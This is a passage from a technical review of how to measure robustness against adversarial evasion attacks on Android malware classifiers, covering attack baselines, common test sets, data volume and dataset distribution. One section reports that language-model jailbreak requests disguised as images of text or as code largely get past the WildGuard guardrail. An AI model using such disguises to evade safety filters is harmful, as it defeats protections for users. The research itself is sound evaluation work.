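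McFadden and colleagues also included a baseline for attacks, comparable to the vanilla model for defences, that picks permitted modifications at random. It shows how much an attack achieves without its strategy. When the surrogate matched the target's type, features and training year, random choice succeeded 62.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the published attack AdvDroidZero, 69.7% for EvadeDroid and 96.6% for REPLICANT. Under these rules, AdvDroidZero's strategy added no measurable benefit over random choice.

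All the attacks used the same set of modifications except AdvDroidZero, which McFadden and colleagues gave a reduced set of 662 because it performs poorly when it has many to choose from. In a side experiment with DREBIN features, AdvDroidZero succeeded 51.8% of the time with the reduced set and REPLICANT 76.6%. The full set raised REPLICANT to 95.5% but lowered AdvDroidZero to 34.7%. The advantage of REPLICANT's strategy therefore clearly depends on the modification set, since it was 25 percentage points with the reduced set and 61 with the full one. Testing attacks under the same conditions makes the comparison fair, but those conditions may not suit every attack. For example, AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid normally use the target's confidence scores, which are not available under these rules.

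Comparing models on equal terms also requires running the attack afresh on each one. McFadden and colleagues created adversarial examples that fooled a surrogate, then submitted them unchanged to a target of the same kind trained on different apps. Only 59.4% evaded the target, compared with 96.6% when REPLICANT could adapt to the target's outputs, though it then had up to 20 tries per app. Testing a hardened model on examples made for the vanilla one would likewise overstate the gain, because some of them would fail only because they were made for a different model.

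### Malware that every classifier detects

McFadden and colleagues keep the malware samples the same across classifiers by attacking only the malware that every classifier detects. They select these samples separately for each feature space and each repetition of the experiment. Using the same samples matters just as much when subtracting $R_v$ from $R_h$, because if the vanilla and hardened models were each tested on the malware they detected themselves, part of the difference could come from the samples.

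But the common set leaves out any malware that even one classifier misses, and in this study that is most of the malware. Classifiers trained on 2021 apps missed an average of 36% of other malware from the same year, 64% of the malware from 2022, 87% from 2023 and 95% from 2024. The common set cannot be larger than what the weakest classifier detects, so on average it contains at most 36% of the malware from 2022 and 5% of that from 2024.

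Scores on this set are therefore a poor guide to overall protection. Suppose a detector catches 13% of new malware before any attack and resists 90% of the attacks on those samples. Its robust accuracy is 90%, yet it stops only about 12% of the malware that attackers send. The set also depends on which classifiers are compared. Adding one weak detector removes samples from the set, which can change the scores of all the others.

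The ELSA competition avoids this loss by counting all malicious test apps, but this mixes ordinary misses with evasions. Reporting both figures would isolate the effect of an attack, using the common set, and show how much malware gets through, using the full set.

### Is perfect knowledge the worst case?

An attack with full access to a model may not give the lowest robust accuracy, though researchers often assume it does. An ideal attacker with full access would do at least as well as a less informed one permitted the same changes, because it could do everything the other could. But a particular algorithm may make poor use of that access or have a worse set of changes to choose from.

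Bostani and colleagues argue that the assumption fails for malware. They used PGD to harden neural networks trained on DREBIN features from the DREBIN20 dataset, and varied the fraction of adversarial examples. In most cases, the networks were less robust against EvadeDroid, a zero-knowledge attack, than against PK-Greedy, a perfect-knowledge attack. The researchers conclude that EvadeDroid was the stronger attack.

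This evidence is weaker than it seems because it rests on relative gains, whereas comparing the strength of two attacks requires their success rates on the same model. For example, hardening might cut the success rate of a perfect-knowledge attack from 90% to 54%, and that of a zero-knowledge attack from 40% to 32%. The zero-knowledge attack succeeds less often both before and after hardening, but the model looks less robust against it because the relative gain is only 20%, compared with 40% for the perfect-knowledge attack.

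Another experiment by Bostani and colleagues gives mixed results. The table shows the robust accuracy that networks gained from adversarial training with PGD.

| Features | Perturbation bound | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 50 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| DREBIN | 80 | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| RAMDA | 50 | 47.4 | 59.4 |
| RAMDA | 90 | 45.7 | 57.6 |

EvadeDroid has the lower figure in only one of the four rows. PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid also make different modifications, as Bostani and colleagues point out, so the effect of the attacker's knowledge is confounded with the effect of the permitted modifications.

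McFadden and colleagues, who call PK-Greedy APG, remove the second difference. With a matching surrogate, APG succeeded 77.7% of the time, against 69.7% for EvadeDroid. Both attacks saw only labels from the target, so this does not test perfect knowledge. The result suggests that EvadeDroid's search is not generally better when both attacks choose from the same modifications. But EvadeDroid beat APG on three of the seven detectors (the random forest, RAMDA and DRMD), so neither attack alone would have found the worst case for every model.

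McFadden and colleagues give attackers full access to the model when they measure the effect of hardening. They do this partly because defenders have complete access to their own models and can test them against the strongest realistic attack. Full access also makes a failed attack easier to interpret, because when a limited attack fails, the model may be robust or the attacker may have lacked the information to find an existing weakness.

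The REPLICANT results illustrate the second reason. The attack's success rate fell from 96.6% with a matching surrogate to 73.0% when the surrogate differed in type, features and training year. The target detectors were no more robust; the attacker had worse information. Full access also makes the gain easier to calculate. The full-access version of REPLICANT succeeded 99.9% of the time against unhardened detectors over three years of test data, so $R_v$ is close to zero and the gain is almost equal to robust accuracy after hardening.

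An attack with full access to the detector can still search poorly. On detectors hardened with APG, the full-access version of APG succeeded 35.6% of the time and that of REPLICANT 62.4%, although both were allowed the same modifications. Bostani and colleagues recommend testing against both perfect-knowledge and zero-knowledge attacks, which is sound advice, though their evidence for it is mixed. A stricter score would count a sample as detected only if the detector still flagged it after every attack in the test.

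### The same problem in language-model filters

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they measure the effect of a guardrail, a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests before they reach the model. The model has usually learned to refuse such requests too. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that published safety scores combine the guardrail's blocks with the model's refusals, and the total is credited to the guardrail.

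Refusals by the guardrail and refusals by the model are easy to count separately, because when the guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers. Zhang and colleagues put WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, in front of two models that accept text and images, and calculated its share of all refusals using 100 harmful requests in each setting.

WildGuard's share of the refusals depended on what text it received. When the request arrived as a picture of text, WildGuard never received it and produced none of the refusals. When WildGuard received a request that the attacker had disguised in text, its share was 41–45%. When the evaluators gave it the undisguised request, which a real guardrail would never receive, its share rose to 99%.

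Zhang and colleagues also measured attack success without the guardrail, and that measurement serves as the vanilla baseline. The last column of the table shows the relative gain calculated from their figures.

| Request and what WildGuard read | Model | WildGuard's share of refusals | Attack success without → with WildGuard | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised text | InternVL3 | 100% | 5% → 0% | 100% |
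| Undisguised text | Pixtral | 100% | 45% → 0% | 100% |
| Picture of the text, which it could not read | Pixtral | 0% | 60% → 59% | 2% |
| Text disguised as code, read as sent | Pixtral | 44% | 60% → 44% | 27% |
| Text disguised as code, original request supplied | Pixtral | 99% | 60% → 1% | 98% |

A low attack success rate is only meaningful alongside the false alarm rate, as with malware detectors. In the same study, the defence with the best safety score on Google's Gemini models refused 74–100% of harmless requests.

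The share of refusals also differs from the gain. WildGuard produced every refusal in the first two rows, but it prevented 45 successful attacks per 100 requests on Pixtral and only five on InternVL3, because InternVL3 would have resisted nearly all of those requests without the guardrail.

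## The effect of data volume

Studies usually report the amount of training data as a single number, such as 150,000 apps. In adversarial training, "more data" can mean more clean samples, more distinct malware samples, more adversarial examples generated during training, or more updates to the model's weights.

These four quantities can change separately. Adding 100,000 benign apps gives the training attack no new malware to alter. Adding repackaged copies of known malware increases the file count but adds few distinct samples. Running more epochs (passes through the training set) produces more adversarial examples and updates from the same apps.

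Usually, though, they change together. Suppose a training set contains $N$ apps, of which $M$ are malware. Training runs for $E$ epochs in batches of $B$ apps, and in each epoch the attack makes one adversarial example from each malware sample in a fraction $a$ of the malware. Then:

$$\text{updates} = \frac{E N}{B}, \qquad \text{adversarial examples} = E\,a\,M$$

The table applies these formulas to batches of 500 apps, with 10% malware and an adversarial fraction of 50%.

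| | 75,000 apps, 40 epochs | 75,000 apps, 80 epochs | 150,000 apps, 20 epochs | 150,000 apps, 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware samples | 7,500 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Weight updates | 6,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Adversarial examples generated | 150,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |

A team that doubles its dataset and still trains for 40 epochs moves from the first column to the last. This doubles the number of updates as well as the number of apps, so either could explain an improvement. Training all four models would separate the two effects. The number of adversarial examples would still change with the number of updates, and separating those two would require changing the adversarial fraction too.

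Extra updates can reduce robustness. In adversarial training on images, robust accuracy on the test set often peaks and then declines while robust accuracy on the training set keeps improving, a pattern called robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that it is more severe with large perturbation bounds than with small ones. Training on a larger dataset for the same number of epochs adds updates, which may offset some of the benefit of the new samples.

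### Why robustness can require more samples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a robust classifier can need many more samples than an ordinary one. Their main example is deliberately simple. Each sample $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, both equally likely. The numbers follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around an unknown vector $\theta^*$ for one class and around $-\theta^*$ for the other:

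$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\; \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \le c\, d^{1/4}$$

The entries of $\theta^*$ are typically about 1 in size, while the noise $\sigma$ can be much larger, so each number carries only a little information about the label. The attacker may shift every number by up to $\varepsilon$. Schmidt and colleagues proved three results, in which each $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $d$:

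- With high probability, one training sample is enough for an error of at most 1% on unaltered data.
- For an error of at most 1% under attack, $n \ge c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ samples are enough, if $\varepsilon$ is between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. Below that range, one sample is again enough.
- If $n \le c_3\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, every learning algorithm has an expected error under attack of almost 50%, which is no better than guessing. This result assumes that $\sigma = c_1 d^{1/4}$ and that $\theta^*$ is itself drawn at random.

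A rough calculation explains the $\sqrt{d}$. The classifier averages the training samples, after reversing the sign of those with label $-1$, to get a weight vector $\hat w$. It then labels a new sample by the sign of the score $\langle \hat w, x\rangle$, the weighted sum of its numbers. The size of this score is typically about $d$. Averaging leaves an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each weight. On unaltered data, these errors largely cancel out across the $d$ numbers. An attacker, however, can push every number against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. While the errors are larger than the true weights, that sum is about $d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the attack fails only if

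$$\varepsilon\,\frac{d\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} < d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

When the number of features grows 100-fold, robustness requires about 10 times as many samples, while one sample is still enough for ordinary accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) shows that the gap can be far wider. It constructs problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but finding a robust one takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

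### Yes/no features

Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model with binary features, which looks more like malware data. In this Bernoulli model, every entry of $\theta^*$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each feature of a sample agrees with the corresponding entry of $y\,\theta^*$ with probability $\tfrac12 + \tau$. If $\tau \ge c\,d^{-1/4}$, one sample is again enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%.

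Linear classifiers still need many more samples under attack. With $\tau = c_1 d^{-1/4}$ and $\varepsilon < 3\tau$, their expected error is at least $\tfrac12 - \gamma$ whenever

$$n \le c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\gamma^2 d}{\log(d/\gamma)},$$

for any $\gamma$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$. The bound contains $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, but the relevant values of $\varepsilon$ shrink as $d^{-1/4}$, so the requirement again grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$.

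A non-linear classifier closes this gap by rounding every feature to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$, which undoes any shift smaller than 1, and then applying the linear classifier learned from one sample. Its error under attack is at most 1%. Rounding also helped on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are almost all black or white, where networks with a built-in thresholding layer needed far fewer images to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

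DREBIN vectors resemble the Bernoulli data because they consist of yes/no features, many of which are only weakly informative. The attacks differ, however, so the Bernoulli result does not show that a neural network for malware detection needs no extra data. In the Bernoulli model, the attacker shifts every feature by a fraction, which produces values that no real sample has, and rounding removes them. A malware author who adds a permission changes one feature from 0 to 1. The new vector is still valid, and rounding leaves it unchanged. The model also assumes balanced classes and features that are independent within each class, while malware is usually the smaller class and changes to an app often switch on several features at once.

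Other theoretical work limits the attacker by the number of features it can flip. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies rules that give a positive label only when every feature on some list is present. With $d$ features and uniformly random data, a number of samples polynomial in $d$ is enough if the attacker can flip about $\log d$ features, but not if the number of flips grows faster than $\log d$. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) shows that the number of samples needed for such rules grows exponentially with the number of permitted flips. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) extends this lower bound to every class that contains these rules, including linear classifiers.

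An example shows how the number can get so large. Suppose a rule requires 20 particular features, and each is present at random half the time. Only about one sample in a million satisfies the rule, so a learner will rarely see a positive case. But more than half of all samples have at least 10 of the features, so an attacker who can flip 10 features can turn any of those samples into a positive case.

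These bounds can't be converted directly into a count of apps either. They rely on a definition of error in which the correct label can change when features flip, as in the example. Malware is still malware after an evasion attack, so its correct label doesn't change. Real feature vectors are also sparse and far from uniformly random.

### Worst-case guarantees

Two papers from 2026 reach a conclusion that at first seems to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, keep the correct label fixed under attack, as malware studies do. They measure the complexity of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension $v$, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the family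 is perfectly robust, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ their methods reach a robust error of at most $\eta$ from

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\eta}\right)$$

samples. Apart from constant factors, ordinary learning needs the same number in the worst case. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness has no additional statistical cost when a guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of data.

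Both results can be true because they rest on different comparisons. Schmidt and colleagues chose a distribution on which ordinary learning is exceptionally easy. Linear classifiers with $d$ features have a VC dimension of about $d$, so a worst-case guarantee already requires roughly $d$ samples, more than the $\sqrt{d}$ that robustness requires in the Gaussian model. The theory therefore doesn't determine how much extra data a malware detector needs to be robust. This depends on how easy the detector's ordinary task is, which only an experiment can measure.

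The effect of more data also depends on the training method. Both papers use bagging, which trains many robust models on random parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Ordinary adversarial training produces one model, and Montasser points out that for some problems the error of a single robust model does not shrink to zero however many samples it gets. If a detector stops improving as its dataset grows, a different training method may help where more data of the same kind would not.

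### Early experiments on dataset size

Schmidt and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 images of house numbers. They drew random subsets with equal numbers of images from every class, and each larger subset contained all the smaller ones. The source and class balance therefore stayed the same as the size changed, which makes the design a good model for other fields.

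They also trained networks with several perturbation bounds, and on SVHN with two model sizes, then took the best result for each number of images. Settings that suit 50,000 images may not suit 5,000, so with fixed settings the smaller sets might have looked worse only because the settings were wrong for them. However, choosing the best result by its test score makes every score a little too high. A separate validation set would avoid this.

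The networks needed many more images to reach any given level of accuracy under attack than on unaltered data. On SVHN, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off long before robust accuracy did. A team that stops collecting data when its F1 score levels off might therefore stop too early.

More data does not always improve clean performance, however. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, analysed adversarial training on Gaussian data similar to that of Schmidt and colleagues. They compared the attacker's strength $\varepsilon$ with the signal $\mu$, the average amount by which a feature points towards the correct class:

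| Attack used in training | Loss on clean test data as samples are added |
|---|---|
| Weak ($\varepsilon$ well below $\mu$) | Always falls |
| Medium ($\varepsilon$ slightly below $\mu$) | Falls, rises, then falls again |
| Strong ($\varepsilon$ at least $\mu$) | Rises once there are enough samples |

In this model, adversarial training uses a feature only if its average signal in the training data exceeds $\varepsilon$, because the attacker could cancel a weaker one. In a small sample, the average often exceeds $\varepsilon$ by chance, and using the feature then improves performance on clean data. With more samples, the average settles near $\mu$. If $\mu$ is below $\varepsilon$, training stops using the feature and performance on clean data falls.

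These results show that performance on clean data can fall as the dataset grows, even when nothing is wrong with the new samples. They do not show that more data reduces robustness, because the loss is on clean data. The model is also very simple, and its loss function keeps rewarding confidence in answers that are already correct.

Data volume also affects the robustness of models trained without adversarial examples. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained ordinary image classifiers on nested subsets and attacked the images that each classifier labelled correctly. As the subsets grew, robust accuracy first fell and then rose, turning earliest on MNIST and latest on CIFAR-10. They added images from a generative model to go beyond the original datasets, so at the largest sizes the source of the data changed along with its volume.

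Part of the initial fall may come from attacking a different set of images at each size, since a classifier trained on more data also labels more borderline images correctly. A vanilla model's robustness can change with dataset size whatever the cause, so researchers need a vanilla baseline at every size to measure the gain from adversarial training.

### Recent work on scale

Later experiments use far more images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They fitted a formula in which the loss falls as the number of parameters $P$ and the number of images $D$ grow:

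$$L = \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. Both $E$ and $B$ depend on image quality, so in this formula the benefit of more data does too. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data, partly because some attacks alter an image so much that people mislabel it too.

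They designed the study to find the best use of computing power, and with few exceptions each image appeared only once in training, so more images meant more updates. They used batches of 1,024 images for the smaller datasets and 2,048 for the larger ones, so a 20-fold increase from 5 million to 100 million images increased the number of updates 10-fold. The formula describes the combined effect of more images and more updates.

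Prach and Lampert kept the amount of training constant by increasing the number of epochs by the same factor that they reduced the dataset. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of robust accuracy. Training for longer on the same images helped much less, and the benefit faded. This is the clearest evidence that new samples can matter more than extra updates. But their networks limited how much the output can change when the input changes, instead of using adversarial training. This limit makes it possible to prove a minimum level of robustness without running an attack.

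*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports experiments that varied the number of training images together with the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 6,000 images on MNIST and from 1,000 to 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Robust test error fell consistently as both the number of images and the relative signal strength increased. These training sets are small, so the result cannot show whether the benefit continues at larger sizes.

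Comparing finished models is much less informative than running controlled experiments. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower. However, models trained on more data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59), and ten times as many parameters was associated with a success rate 13.4 points lower. The models also differed in architecture and training method. DINOv2, trained on a carefully selected dataset, was slightly more robust than SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images.

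Which samples are used can matter more than how many. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 by how often a model misclassified them during training, then removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest (*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*).

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
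| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing a fifth of the data raised robust accuracy in one case and lowered it in the other. Both reduced sets had 40,000 images, so neither the number of samples nor the number of updates per epoch can explain the difference. Lee and colleagues found that networks memorise the hardest images during adversarial training. This helps them label new, unaltered images but makes them more vulnerable to attack. Removing more than about the hardest 20% of images made robust accuracy decline again.

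In malware data, the hardest samples might be mislabelled apps or members of rare families. A team that expands its dataset by accepting less certain labels could add many such samples, and its detector might become less robust as the dataset grows. Random subsets avoid this problem because they contain about the same share of hard samples at every size.

### A design for security classifiers

Nearly all this evidence comes from images. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how training data affects robustness and found that most ran experiments only on images and varied one property at a time. No security study appears to have varied training set size in adversarial training while holding the source, period and labels fixed. Rubik's two datasets differ in all of these. McFadden and colleagues attribute some of their robustness gains to more varied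 adversarial examples, but their experiment compares the attacks used in training, not dataset sizes.

The missing experiment could start with 200,000 training apps from one archive and one period, 10% of them malware. Researchers would divide the apps into groups by month and malware family, then draw random subsets with the same proportions of each group. Each subset would contain the smaller ones. With batches of 500 apps, the two arms of the experiment would look like this:

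| Apps | Malware | Equal epochs: epochs | Equal epochs: updates | Equal updates: epochs | Equal updates: updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2,500 | 40 | 2,000 | 320 | 16,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 4,000 | 160 | 16,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 40 | 8,000 | 80 | 16,000 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 40 | 16,000 | 40 | 16,000 |

The arms share the run with 200,000 apps, which leaves seven different runs. Each run needs a vanilla and a hardened model, so the experiment needs at least 14 models before any tuning or repetition. Researchers should retune settings such as the learning rate at every size, with the same number of attempts, and choose the best settings on a fixed validation set. They should also keep the test apps, the test attack and its limit on changed features the same.

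Factors other than data volume could still affect the comparison. Selecting the best 10,000 DREBIN features again for each subset would change the representation along with the volume. Selecting them once, from separate apps, would prevent this. In the equal-updates arm, training on the smallest subset lasts 320 epochs, which risks robust overfitting. Saving checkpoints at regular intervals and reporting results for both the best one on the validation set and the final one would show whether this happened.

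Rare malware families are harder to represent in every subset, since a family with four samples in the full dataset would have, on average, half a sample in the smallest subset. Researchers could include only families with at least eight samples, which keeps the family mix constant but makes the data less realistic. They could instead let larger datasets contain more families. That would answer a more practical question, since collecting more apps usually brings in new families, but it would no longer isolate the effect of the number of samples.

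The design also can't show whether the number of benign apps or the number of malware samples matters more, because both grow together. A further experiment could keep all 180,000 benign apps and vary only the malware, from 2,500 samples to 20,000. Malware would then make up about 1.4% of the smallest set instead of 10%. Repeating malware samples so that they still make up 10% of every batch would keep the class balance in training constant.

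### Reading the results

The two arms are most useful together. The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern in robust accuracy as the number of apps grows.

| Equal epochs | Equal updates | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | New apps improve robustness even without extra updates |
| Rises | Flat | Extra updates cause the rise, and longer training on fewer apps would work as well |
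| Flat | Rises | Small sets overfit when training runs for many epochs, and new apps reduce this |
| Flat | Flat | Something else limits robustness, such as the features, the classifier or the training attack |
| Falls | Falls | The classifier is too inflexible for the larger sets, or the tuning was inadequate |

Prach and Lampert found the first pattern in image research using a different way of making networks robust, which gives some reason to expect it here. A steady rise of five points per doubling would add 15 points between 25,000 and 200,000 apps, enough to explain many disagreements between papers. If the rise were only one point per doubling, the same difference in size would account for three points, and larger gaps would need another explanation.

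Researchers should plot clean performance as a separate curve, because adversarial training with a strong attack could lower it as the data grows. They should also set every model to flag the same share of benign apps.

The vanilla models show whether extra data makes adversarial training itself more effective. In the invented results below, the hardened models have the same scores in both cases.

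| Invented example | 25,000 apps: vanilla → hardened | 200,000 apps: vanilla → hardened | Gain from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 20% → 45% | 35% → 60% | 25 points at both sizes |
| Case 2 | 20% → 45% | 20% → 60% | 25 points, then 40 |

In case 1, the extra apps make every model more robust, and adversarial training still adds 25 points. The relative gain rises from 31% to 38% because the vanilla model trained on the extra apps has less room for improvement. In case 2, the extra apps help only the hardened model, so volume and adversarial training interact. A company that already planned to collect more apps would have a stronger reason to use adversarial training in case 2 than in case 1.

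## The effect of data distribution: source, period and labels

When a company collects more apps, the new ones usually differ from those it already has. They may come from a different store or year, or be labeled under a different rule. Any of these changes can affect a detector's robustness, even if the dataset size and training method stay the same. Researchers can set at least five parts of a distribution separately.

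| Part | What researchers choose | How it could change robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| App market | The stores and archives that supply benign apps and malware | The detector may learn to recognise the store, and attacks may be unable to change those clues |
| Time period | The years of the training and test apps | The detector may only just recognise newer malware, so a few changes are enough to hide it |
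| Malware share | The ratio of malware to benign apps | A detector trained on little malware leans towards "benign", so attacks have less to overcome |
| Family mix | Which families (groups of related malware) appear, and how often | Adversarial training covers the families in the training set and may protect less against others |
| Label threshold | How many antivirus engines must flag an app | A low threshold admits less obvious malware to both training and testing |

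Existing datasets usually differ in several properties at once, such as source, period and labels. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the same years, 2014–2018. Both datasets follow the field's usual advice on time order and malware share, yet all five detectors had consistently higher F1 scores on APIGraph. To find out why, the team drew new samples from AndroZoo, an archive of more than 25 million apps, and varied the suspected causes in separate experiments.

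All of these experiments used unaltered apps, and Chow and colleagues leave attacks to future work. The results therefore show how the distribution affects clean performance, but only suggest how it might affect robustness.

### App markets

In APIGraph, almost every benign app was available on Google Play, but only 10% of the malware was. About 82% of the malware appeared in VirusShare, a malware archive. A detector trained on such data may learn to tell the two sources apart instead of learning what makes an app malicious.

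Chow and colleagues tested this with 60,000 apps, half from Google Play and half from other markets, with equal numbers of benign and malicious apps from each. They drew training sets of 20,000 apps and test sets of 5,000, of which 10% were malware. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the original Drebin method and for HCC.

| Training apps | Test apps | Drebin | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
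| Google Play | Google Play | 0.776 | 0.813 |
| Other markets | Other markets | 0.658 | 0.782 |
| Google Play | Other markets | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Other markets | Google Play | 0.415 | 0.348 |
| Benign from Google Play, malware from other markets | Same mixture | 0.899 | 0.936 |
| Benign from Google Play, malware from other markets | Sources swapped | 0.082 | 0.076 |

In the last two rows, both detectors scored highest when benign apps and malware came from different markets, but their scores fell to about 0.08 when the sources were swapped in the test set. A detector that flagged every app would have scored 0.18, so these detectors had learned mostly to recognise the market.

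A detector could appear robust because it has learned to recognize where its training malware came from. Suppose one app store adds the same update library to every app, and most of the training malware comes from that store. The detector learns to flag the library. An attack that can only add code cannot remove the library, so the detector still catches the altered malware and its robust accuracy is high. But it would miss even unaltered malware from any other store.

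The opposite effect is also possible, because an attacker can add features common on Google Play if the detector treats them as signs of a harmless app. The experiment included no attacks, so it does not show which effect is larger.

### Malware share and family mix

The malware share of a test set affects the F1 score but does not directly affect robust accuracy, which is measured only on malware. For example, a detector that catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps has an F1 score of 0.86 if 42% of the test apps are malware, but 0.71 if 10% are.

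Chow and colleagues built two datasets, each with 19,645 malware samples from 2021–2023. One had 26,946 benign apps, so malware made up 42% of it, and the other had 176,805, which lowered the share to 10%. With the extra benign apps, the average F1 score over time fell from 0.59 to 0.43 for Drebin and from 0.55 to 0.27 for RAMDA. Some of this fall comes from how F1 is calculated, because more benign apps produce more false positives even if the false positive rate stays the same. The rest could come from training, because the training data also had a smaller share of malware and more apps in total.

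The share of malicious apps in the training data matters more for a study of robustness. A model trained on nine benign apps for every malicious one can reduce its average loss by favouring the benign label in uncertain cases. Adversarial training on such data might therefore start from a weaker vanilla model than adversarial training on balanced data. Setting both models to flag the same share of benign apps would remove much of this difference.

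The mix of malware families is harder to control because researchers can change it without noticing. Chow and colleagues measured it using family overlap, the percentage of test malware whose family also appears in the training set. In the Transcendent dataset, new families steadily replaced old ones after 2014, while the APIGraph dataset showed no clear trend.

They then rebuilt Transcendent in two ways, keeping its period, label threshold and monthly malware counts. One version drew only on apps that AndroZoo held when the original team collected its data, up to 2019, and the other drew on everything in the archive in May 2025. The 2025 version had a higher family overlap in 2017 and 2018. Old malware had continued to enter the archive, so the same selection criteria produced a different mix of families. A team that rebuilds a published dataset to test a new defence may therefore get a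 dataset that is easier or harder than the original.

The period depends on which date a team uses. Transcendent sorts apps by a date stored in their code, which malware authors can change and which Android's development tools have removed by default since 2016. APIGraph uses the date when someone first submitted the app to VirusTotal. Chow and colleagues compared those submission dates with Google Play upload dates for apps from 2021–2023. The average similarity between the monthly patterns was between 0.13 and 0.23, where 1 means identical.

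### Label thresholds

A label threshold also filters the dataset, because researchers usually discard apps that have some flags but too few to count as malware. In AndroZoo, a threshold of 4 removes more than 56% of the apps that at least one engine flags. Two teams with different thresholds therefore study different malware, even if they use the same archive and period.

Chow and colleagues collected new malware for both datasets at different thresholds, matching the original number of samples per month. They repeated each sampling three times and measured the area under time (AUT), which is essentially the average F1 score over the test months. The results for HCC on APIGraph were:

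| Malware | AUT, whole test period | AUT, last 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 15 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Resampled, threshold 4 | 0.83 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.03 |
| Resampled, threshold 2 | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.05 |

The fairest comparison is between the two resampled versions, because the original dataset used VirusTotal submission dates. The team could not get those for every app, so it used the dates in the code. Between the resampled versions, lowering the threshold from 4 to 2 cut the AUT by 6 points over the whole period and by 11 points in the last 18 months.

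On Transcendent, the threshold made no statistically significant difference. HCC's AUT was 0.45 at a threshold of 2, 0.46 at 4 (the original data's threshold) and 0.50 at 15. The effect of the threshold thus seems to depend on the rest of the dataset.

McFadden and colleagues ran the corresponding check for robustness. They built a second version of their dataset with a threshold of 4 instead of 2, then repeated the attacks on unhardened detectors. These are the mean success rates over all combinations of surrogate and target:

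| Attack | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 78.8% | 94.1% | 15.3 points |
| APG | 65.2% | 83.8% | 18.6 points |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 82.0% | 20.5 points |
| EvadeDroid | 56.6% | 78.2% | 21.6 points |
| Random choice | 59.4% | 81.8% | 22.4 points |

They give two reasons. First, a higher threshold leaves malware that is easier to recognise, and the detectors missed 46.9% of the malware from 2022 instead of 63.8%. The test includes only samples that every classifier detects, so more malware qualified, and the larger set probably contains more samples that some detectors only just catch. Second, the surrogates also became better detectors, which gave the attacker a closer approximation of the target.

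Better surrogates cannot explain the random attack's rise of 22 points, the largest in the table, because that attack chooses modifications without using the surrogate's predictions. The rise must come from the test malware or from the targets, which were also trained on different data. Better surrogates may have helped the other attacks, but nothing in the results suggests that this was the main effect.

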